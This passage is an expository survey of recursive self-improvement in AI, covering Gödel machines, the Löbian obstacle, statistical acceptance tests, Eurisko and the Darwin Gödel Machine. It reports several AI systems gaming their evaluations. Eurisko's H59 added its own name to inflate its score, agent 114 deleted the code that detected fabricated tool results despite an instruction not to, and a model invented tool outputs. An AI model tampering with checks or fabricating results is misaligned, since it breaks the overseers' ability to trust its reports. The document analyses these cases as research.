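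Rice's theorem looks more damaging, because it rules out a general procedure for deciding almost any interesting question about what programs do, including whether two programs are equivalent. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a Gödel machine has a limited lifetime and will encounter only finitely many events. The machine also needs to settle only the specific cases it faces. The toy payroll machine, for example, has to show that one routine is faster for at most 10,000 payslips.

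This answer removes the objection in principle, but a finite question can still take far too long to settle. A machine with limited resources gains nothing from a proof it could find only after its lifetime ends.

### Trusting a successor

A self-improving program also needs a way to trust the program that replaces it. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem with "tiling" agents, idealized programs that approve building successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper, explains that the most obvious way to build such agents runs into a difficulty related to Gödel's work, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb.

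Löb's theorem concerns a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic. It says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. If □P stands for "T proves P", the theorem is:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

Assume that T proves □P → P. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Gödel's method for building self-referring statements gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P.
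2. If T proves L, it also proves that it does so. Combining L with this fact gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. The assumption was □P → P, so T proves □L → P. But that is L, so T has proved L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With step 3, this gives P.

So T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

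Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the AI must infer from "T proves this action is safe" that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only for actions it has already proved safe. It would therefore have to check the successor's decisions in advance, which removes much of the point of building a successor that can handle situations its predecessor never considered.

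One way around this obstacle is to give each generation a weaker system than the one before. A system T₁ can consist of T₀ plus the statement that everything T₀ proves is true, and T₂ can extend T₁ in the same way. An AI that reasons in T₁₀ can then trust a successor that reasons in T₉. But after ten generations the AI reasons in T₀ and can't trust another successor in this way. Other constructions leave the level as an unspecified number that falls by one with each generation, so that a single proof covers every starting level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem.

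A participant in an online discussion of the paper suggested a simpler rule. The AI would check only that its successor requires the same kind of proof and passes on the same restriction. This rule avoids the obstacle because the AI no longer tries to prove that the successor's actions are safe, but it also prevents later generations from improving their logic.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution, since an AI can be 99.9% confident in its future conclusions without claiming to have proved that they are right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason this way, though he did not show that they would approve of successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing such approval for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions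 of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence. The results apply to idealized agents and don't provide a way to check a real program.

The obstacle affects some of a Gödel machine's rewrites more than others, because the target theorem compares two futures and doesn't require either to be safe. If a rewrite runs the same searcher at twice the speed, a proof may show that the new machine will do what the old one would have done, only sooner, without settling whether the searcher's later theorems are true. A rewrite that installs a searcher with new axioms is harder to justify, because its value depends on whether the new searcher's theorems will be true.

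### Proof for goals, insight for designs

Yudkowsky also came to want proof, mainly to keep an AI's goals stable. He made the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, using chip design as his model. A manufacturer cannot correct a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers check the design beforehand with formal proof. Since a computer checks every step, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten.

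Software at that time could not design and verify a whole chip alone, because the number of possible steps grows too quickly with the length of a proof. Human engineers guided the search, and the computer checked the result. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI modifying its own code could do both jobs, inventing large designs as people do and verifying them as reliably as a computer does. He thought this was one way an AI might stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes.

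Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each of a million rewrites has an independent one-in-a-million chance of altering the AI's goals, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Testing can rarely show that a risk is that small, but a correct proof would rule it out if its assumptions hold.

Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to change its goals just because it could. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not want people to die. The Gödel machine has the same safeguard. Schmidhuber wrote that it could replace its utility function with one that promised huge, unfounded rewards only after proving that the change was useful according to its present utility function.

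Neither safeguard helps if the original goal is wrong, because a proof of stability would preserve the mistake. A proof also requires an exact statement of what must stay the same. Engineers can define correct multiplication, but nobody has written a formal definition of "beneficial to people". One machine learning researcher doubted that an AI could prove its self-modifications safe, or that it needed to. He pointed out that nearly all learning is already a kind of self-modification.

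### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) describe several ways to build the machine, which differ in how they search for proofs. They had written a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to run a first version whose code could refer to itself. The work was still in progress in October 2013, when Steunebrink described the machine as a "Solver" and a "Searcher" running in parallel in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

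Nobody has publicly shown a Gödel machine that proved and carried out a valuable improvement to a complex AI system. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that this is difficult because changes to learning systems require an adequate model and proof. One response, used in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), is to replace proof with testing. Wu and colleagues instead keep a weaker guarantee.

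### Statistical evidence in place of proof

In a statistical Gödel machine, a separate process proposes a change, and the system compares the changed version with the current one on fresh test examples. It accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough. The designers set an error budget δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, and divide it among the tests. For example, the k-th test can use

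α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

where α_k is the highest acceptable chance that the test passes a useless change. If δ is 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. However many tests follow, the total never exceeds 5%, so neither does the chance of a single false acceptance.

The system loses two of the Gödel machine's guarantees. It shows only that the new version scores higher on a chosen measure, not that switching beats every later alternative. It also has parts that it may not rewrite, while Schmidhuber's optimality argument requires that no software be protected in this way. The programs that score the candidates, protect the test data and record the budget must stay outside the system's control, or a change could raise its score by altering the test.

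Confirming an improvement also takes more evidence as the budget runs down. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is sufficient for one simple test. For an 80% chance of confirming a one-percentage-point improvement, it gives about 203,000 paired examples at the first test and 327,000 at the tenth. More efficient tests can need fewer examples, but stricter significance levels always make small improvements harder to confirm.

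Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program for numerical integration (estimating the area under a curve) with seven settings. In one version of the task, a simple rule that accepted any change that looked better on eight examples made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical machine made none and solved 77.66% of problems at the end, compared with 75.82% for the simple rule, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% level, without a shared error budget, also led to no non-improving changes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical machine. In another version, even the simple rule made no non-improving changes, so the benefit of a lifetime guarantee depends heavily on the task.

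They also trained a small image classifier and proposed two successive changes to it. The first raised accuracy on fresh draws from a confirmation set by 11.9 percentage points, and the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but the gain disappeared in confirmation, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are far too few to test the long-run error rate.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit relevant to recursive self-improvement. If every test uses fresh evidence, the amount of evidence per test is bounded in a technical sense, and the total error budget is finite, then the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. To keep accepting changes indefinitely, it would need stronger evidence over time or a justified way of reusing old evidence.

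*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a looser standard that leaves more room for progress. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm, so the number of permitted mistakes can grow with the number of successes. The paper applies TRUST to agents that edit their own scaffold while the language model's weights stay fixed. Across three benchmarks and two models, a rule that accepted any change with a higher score let in harmful or useless changes 45.59% of the time, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also achieved the largest average final gain, 24.84 percentage points.

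TRUST draws its test examples from a fixed pool, so changes chosen using earlier results may suit those examples better than new ones. The designers must set a limit on this bias, and the guarantee holds only if the true bias stays below it. Gao and colleagues also treat the process that proposes changes as fixed, so their analysis covers an agent that gets better at its tasks but not one that rewrites its own method of finding improvements.

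## Self-rewriting by trial and error

The statistical Gödel machine and TRUST, described in the last section, limit how often a program accepts a bad change. Most programs that have rewritten themselves had no such limit. They tried a change, measured the result and kept the change if it scored well. Eurisko worked this way in the early 1980s, and since 2023 researchers have built systems in which a language model proposes the changes.

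### Rules that edit rules

Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976 because AM, his earlier program for finding interesting ideas in mathematics, couldn't invent new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it moved into. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by editing these programs, using about 250 heuristics to choose the edits. For example, it had a definition of a set whose members are all sets, and replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a new concept, a list whose members are all lists.

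Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic can edit another. One heuristic was to generalize operations that had succeeded many times. Eurisko applied it to a successful heuristic called H12 and replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met more often, but it was never useful more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of these only some of the time, recorded the results, and permanently kept the one about AND and OR and a variant of another.

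This is a small example of a program learning to improve itself. Eurisko had much less success with its ordinary code. It discovered that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object in memory, could sometimes replace EQUAL, a slower test of whether their contents match. When it made this replacement in its own code, a few of the changes helped, but most introduced bugs. Its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled its activity always produced bugs.

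### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is best known for winning a war game, Traveller, in which players have a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that some fifty factors go into designing one ship. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then simulated battles, looked for differences between the winning and losing fleets, and turned those differences into heuristics that guided its next designs.

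Eurisko started with about 20 large ships, as most human players did. It ended with 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone. Over 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked.

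Lenat also used Eurisko to simulate animals competing and reproducing. The animals hardly improved under random mutation, but they improved quickly once Eurisko had learned which changes tend to go together. In one generation, for example, an animal could acquire thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Blind search rarely finds such coordinated changes. Eurisko found them by learning from experience, without any theory of why the traits belong together.

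### Heuristics that fooled the scoring

Eurisko scored the worth of every heuristic on a scale up to 1,000. One of the first it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever any heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture. This is probably the cheating that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2001.

The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. The statistical Gödel machine needs a protected area for the same reason.

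Another heuristic was that Eurisko should delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko also found loopholes in Traveller. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat didn't mind, because he wanted to win the tournament, but he said that few of the discoveries would apply to real naval design. Someone planning a real fleet would have considered such a design a failure.

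### Why small edits stopped working

Lenat came to think that AM had worked largely because Lisp suits mathematics. Many useful mathematical concepts are very short programs in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produces another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its edits succeeded less often.

Eurisko's heuristics were at first hard to improve through small edits. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them over a page of code, and almost any small edit to code that long does damage. Over six years, Lenat and the program split the two parts into many smaller fields, each for one kind of content, such as what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to produce useful heuristics.

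In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown again traced AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics. Their explanation fits the payroll example, where the edits help only when made together. A good representation can turn several such edits into one that helps by itself.

A program that improves by small edits therefore depends on a representation that suits them. Eurisko could add new kinds of field, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people supplied much of the representation. In set theory and number theory, it considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and judged 200 of them interesting, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to those subjects. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

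Other researchers had trouble judging what the programs had achieved. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program performed impressively but its techniques were so obscure that others had little to build on. Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out", but said that Lenat had at least kept trying to explain its problems. Haase also built his own successor to AM, Cyrano.

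In 2002, Yudkowsky complained that later AI programs had hardly ever reused Eurisko's design, and that even Lenat's next project, Cyc, apparently did not. Cyrano was an exception. Yudkowsky thought self-improving heuristics would have been useful even if only for tuning the settings of other programs. He guessed that nobody had reused them because the source code was not public and the system was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

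### Language models propose the changes

Language models offer a way around Lenat's problem with long pieces of code. A model trained on a lot of code can often make a sensible change to a page of it, even if nobody has divided the page into small fields.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a function that scores it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is also a program, STOP then applies it to itself:

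I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. Each round changes only the improver, not the model's weights.

According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, the average score rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. This supports Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement needs some intelligence to begin with. The STOP experiments suggest that reading code matters, since the model found significant improvements less often when Zelikman and colleagues replaced the scoring function's source code with an English description. The code may help because it shows exactly what will score well, though a model can also use this to exploit the scoring.

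### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it work on software. The scaffold started with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system rewrites the scaffold but not the model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
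2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and a record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The agent makes this change to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works and can edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

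1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After ten offspring its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the 0.047 of an untried agent that solves only 20%. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker versions. This helped in the main run, where the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

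The system ran for 80 rounds on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of it with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
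| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the effect of removing self-improvement. Agents still got better at programming tasks, but the original agent made every change. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Letting improved agents make the changes added about another ten points on each benchmark.

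That comparison has some weaknesses. The full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but they don't report repeated runs for the reduced versions. The Polyglot scores in the table also come from a small subset of the tasks. The best agent's score was lower on the whole benchmark, at 30.7%, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores partly rewards luck.

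### What later systems rewrote

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, judges agents more directly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that it combines the results of all an agent's descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its descendants solve 30%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants solve 45%. B is then the better ancestor, even though it solves fewer tasks itself.

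The machine has to estimate the long-term value of each agent's descendants from those tested so far. For each family, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the family's record, then develops the family with the highest draw. A family with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes has the highest draw. The machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-term value of each agent's descendants would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but no real system has that knowledge.

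AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, rewrites algorithms but not itself. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that its search procedure stays fixed. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of the language models it runs on. Faster training produces the same model sooner, much as a compiler that compiles itself does the same job in less time.

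*Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on a human-written procedure to decide what to change next. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it in one program that can edit both. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes an opposite approach, Dream-RSI, which improves the strategy for exploring new ideas by replaying records of past discoveries but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

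*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², an agent for AI research that proposes changes to its own code. AIDE² tests the modified versions on research tasks and keeps those that do best on evaluations hidden from the agent. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and ways to compress the growing record of its work.

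| System | What it rewrites | What selects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics, concepts and kinds of field | Worth scores, simulations and Lenat's judgement |
| STOP | The improver program | How well it improves other programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold of a coding agent | Programming benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for a given problem | A score for the algorithm |
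| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A coding agent | The agent's descendants' results |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure that modifies it | Tests on tasks in several fields |
| AIDE² | The code of an AI research agent | Hidden evaluations |

### Gaming the test again

The Darwin Gödel Machine repeated H59's trick in a new form. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long input, it sometimes wrote what looked like a record of running a tool, including invented results, without running it. Zhang and colleagues set the system the goal of preventing this. They added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool.

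The best honest solution, agent 96, scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored 2 after only two changes to the original. It removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the test could no longer detect invented results. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common without this precaution.

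In the main experiment, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the tasks the agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues read the records and changes but found no agent whose code contained answers to particular tests.

AIDE² is more encouraging. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which its agents gamed the scoring fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for a strong agent designed by people. A rate of 32% is still high, but nobody had selected for the drop. It may have happened because hidden evaluations don't reward tricks that raise only the visible score.

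*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the agent a written rule not to modify the tests or the evaluation system. Agent 114 broke a similar rule, so a rule like this needs to be backed by a barrier that the agent cannot edit, such as Lenat's protected code.

### Whether the gains carry over

An improvement that helps with only one benchmark or one model is closer to tuning than to greater intelligence. Zhang and colleagues took their best agents from the SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot runs and tested each with other models and on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench Verified agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Polyglot agent had been tested with OpenAI's o3-mini.

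| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
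| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues take all of these results as evidence of general improvement. The first three rows support that claim, but the rest are much weaker evidence. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either Claude model, so most of its gains seem specific to o3-mini.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better design and how much from extra computing. One improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine found was to attempt a task several times and let a model choose the best answer, which doesn't require a self-improving system. *Dalek* cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that compared automatically evolved scaffolds with simply using more computing on each task, under the same budget. The scaffolds did not consistently do better, and their gains carried over to new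 tasks only to a limited extent.

By contrast, AIDE²'s best agent matched or beat the strong human-designed agent, and its improvements carried over to tasks and fields outside the run.

### Insight in the proposals, evolution in the choice

These systems fall between the two methods that Yudkowsky contrasted. The model's proposals involve some understanding. For example, the original editing tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change a file only by overwriting all of it. One agent swapped this tool for a command that replaces a given piece of text, but makes no change if the text appears more than once. The agent also wrote tests for the command. The change affects many lines that only work together, so random edits would practically never produce it, yet the system found this and other improvements in only 80 attempts. However, the model may have been recalling a known design, because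 programmers had already built similar tools.

But the system's understanding of its scaffold was unreliable. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench Verified run could still edit code, and an engineer who understood the scaffold well would not break it about half the time. The system can tolerate this failure rate because it tests every agent and discards the broken ones, as in natural selection.

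Testing a change doesn't explain why it helped or why an agent failed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* makes this criticism of most such systems, which accept a change when the model judges it useful or a single overall score rises. It cites a study that tried to diagnose failures in teams of agents automatically from their records. The method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. These figures suggest that it is still difficult to trace a change in performance to the algorithm responsible, as an AI can in Yudkowsky's third epoch of understanding.

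### Whether anything got better at improving

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes that, in recursive self-improvement, a change that the system keeps must affect how it produces the next one. Eurisko's heuristic about AND and OR meets this criterion, as do STOP's improvers and the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine. AlphaEvolve does not when it works on someone else's algorithm.

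However, it is easier for one change to affect the next than to improve it. The best evidence of improvement again comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison of two runs, each of which produced 80 agents on SWE-bench Verified. When improved agents made the changes, 41 of the 80 could still edit code, compared with 26 when the starting agent made every change. Each working agent also needed a full round of testing, at about $350 for 60 tasks, so testing may account for much of the difference in cost between the two runs.

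This is a modest improvement in the ability to improve, based on one run of each version. It doesn't show that each round of gains makes the next one larger. A stronger test would take versions of the improver from several points in a run, give each the same starting program and budget, and compare how much each one improves it. STOP's scoring of improvers comes close to this. AIDE²'s seven improvements in eight days don't show whether gains build on each other, because later improvements may have been no easier to find than earlier ones.

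*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, made gains across several fields by making the procedure for self-modification editable. But *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* cites a 2026 study in which agents behaved worse when they could modify more of themselves. The system it presents keeps both the model and the improvement procedure fixed.

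The language model limits all systems that improve only a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say their machine could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they did not try this because of the computing it would take. They also kept the method of choosing agents from the archive fixed. They write that letting the system improve that method could take exponentially more computing to reach the same results.

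## Programmers and the AI working together in the early stages

Yudkowsky expected programmers to do nearly all the work on a seed AI at first and to hand over small pieces of it as the AI became able to understand them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, ran for 80 rounds without a programmer choosing any of its changes.

### The first tasks

The chicken-and-egg problem that Yudkowsky described limits what the AI can do at first. Until its parts think together, the programmers can use only whatever intelligence each part shows on its own. Even then, the AI would be weak, so the programmers would start it on a small part of itself with a simple measure of success, such as the average time per lookup for a routine that looks up stored memories.

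A weak AI can still help programmers tune code because, like a compiler, it does repetitive work quickly and without tiring. Suppose a lookup routine has 200 settings with 50 possible values each, and the AI tries every value of every setting in turn. The 10,000 trials take under three hours at one second each. A programmer who spent a minute on each would need about four working weeks. A short script could run the same trials, though, so the AI adds something only if it understands the routine well enough to skip values that can't help or to notice that two settings affect each other.

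Yudkowsky also thought it would be unhealthy for programmers to have a permanent role in adjusting the AI's concepts. When they felt tempted to interfere, the AI could make the adjustment through its own deliberate thinking, if it had advanced far enough.

In June 2000, a correspondent on a mailing list doubted that anyone could start with a task as hard as building a program that writes a better programmer than itself. Yudkowsky replied that this was the final goal, and that the project should start with an AI that "can perceive a single function", a short named piece of a program like either of the Fibonacci examples. The programmers would first write the AI's sense for code, then move beyond programming in the usual sense to train its concepts and teach it how to think with them.

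### How a part becomes the AI's own work

When the AI improves one of its parts, it becomes a cause of that part alongside the people who built it. Yudkowsky calls this the beginning of the AI's self-encapsulation. If the AI later becomes more capable, it may be able to improve the part again.

Suppose the lookup routine takes 100 milliseconds, and the AI finds a repeated step and cuts the time to 80. The programmers then enlarge the AI's working memory so that it can consider two routines at once. They weren't thinking about lookups, but the larger memory lets the AI compare the lookup routine with the one that stores memories and see that both sort the same list. It makes the storing routine keep the list in order, and the lookup time falls to 60 milliseconds.

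The chain of improvements may well end there. If lookups take up 4% of the AI's thinking time, cutting them by a quarter saves 1%, and an AI that thinks 1% faster is unlikely to find anything it missed before.

How often these secondary improvements happen depends on how many of its own parts the AI has already worked on. If each improvement by the programmers gives the AI a 5% chance of finding a new improvement in any given part it has worked on, then three such parts yield about one secondary improvement for every seven by the programmers. With 100 parts, there are five for every one by the programmers, which raises the question of whether the process could continue without them.

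### Four epochs of shared work

The 2002 paper divides the partnership into four epochs.

1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler. Programmers who use it are not noticeably more effective than programmers with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands a few components and improves them, but the total is small beside what the programmers do. A major improvement by the programmers very occasionally triggers a secondary one. The AI's work on itself shows that the project is advancing but doesn't significantly speed it up.
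3. The AI's improvements are significant, and it may have taken over a large portion of the programmers' work. It may even depend on its own programming to keep functioning. But development is still "strongly" programmer-dominated, because nearly all progress comes from the programmers' creativity.
4. Development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, and the programmers are better at it. Alternatively, they may simply have more thinking time, because there are many of them or the AI is slow.

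Yudkowsky acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In the obvious next epoch, the AI would contribute about as much as the programmers, and in the one after that, it would contribute more. He left these out because they raise the question of how well a seed AI of human-level intelligence would program, which was "generally considered taboo within the field of AI". Earlier researchers had claimed human equivalence for their programs and fallen short, and their successors had become reluctant to discuss it.

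The third and fourth epochs differ in whose ideas drive progress, so an AI could do most of the work and still be in the third. Most of the figures that AI companies have published measure how much of the work AI does, so they aren't enough to show that an AI has reached the fourth.

### What the companies have counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the best-known figure for AI-written code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase that May, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. The company's leaders had said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has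 gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, not people.

Some of Claude's work closely resembles the tasks Yudkowsky had in mind for a young AI. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is and does not carry over to real training.

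Boredom also matters, as he expected. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Nobody would have done this work by hand. The engineer in charge guessed that it would have taken a person four years, partly because fixing other people's bugs is slow and painstaking.

Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score placed the strong model's performance between the result of weak supervision (0%) and the result of training on correct answers (100%). Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The task was far larger than any Yudkowsky proposed for a young AI,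 and the agents designed every experiment themselves, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

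Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic used AI to help judge work that AI had done, and that the company acknowledges this is a risk. No standard method exists yet, so other companies' figures may not be comparable.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that by September the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the research staff worked.

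OpenAI also counted how often people had to step in. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding sessions with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure does not show how often people stepped in and the agent still failed. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction.

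### An outside check

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and because earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

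Anthropic's June figures include a similar poll from March, in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. The median estimate was about four times. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

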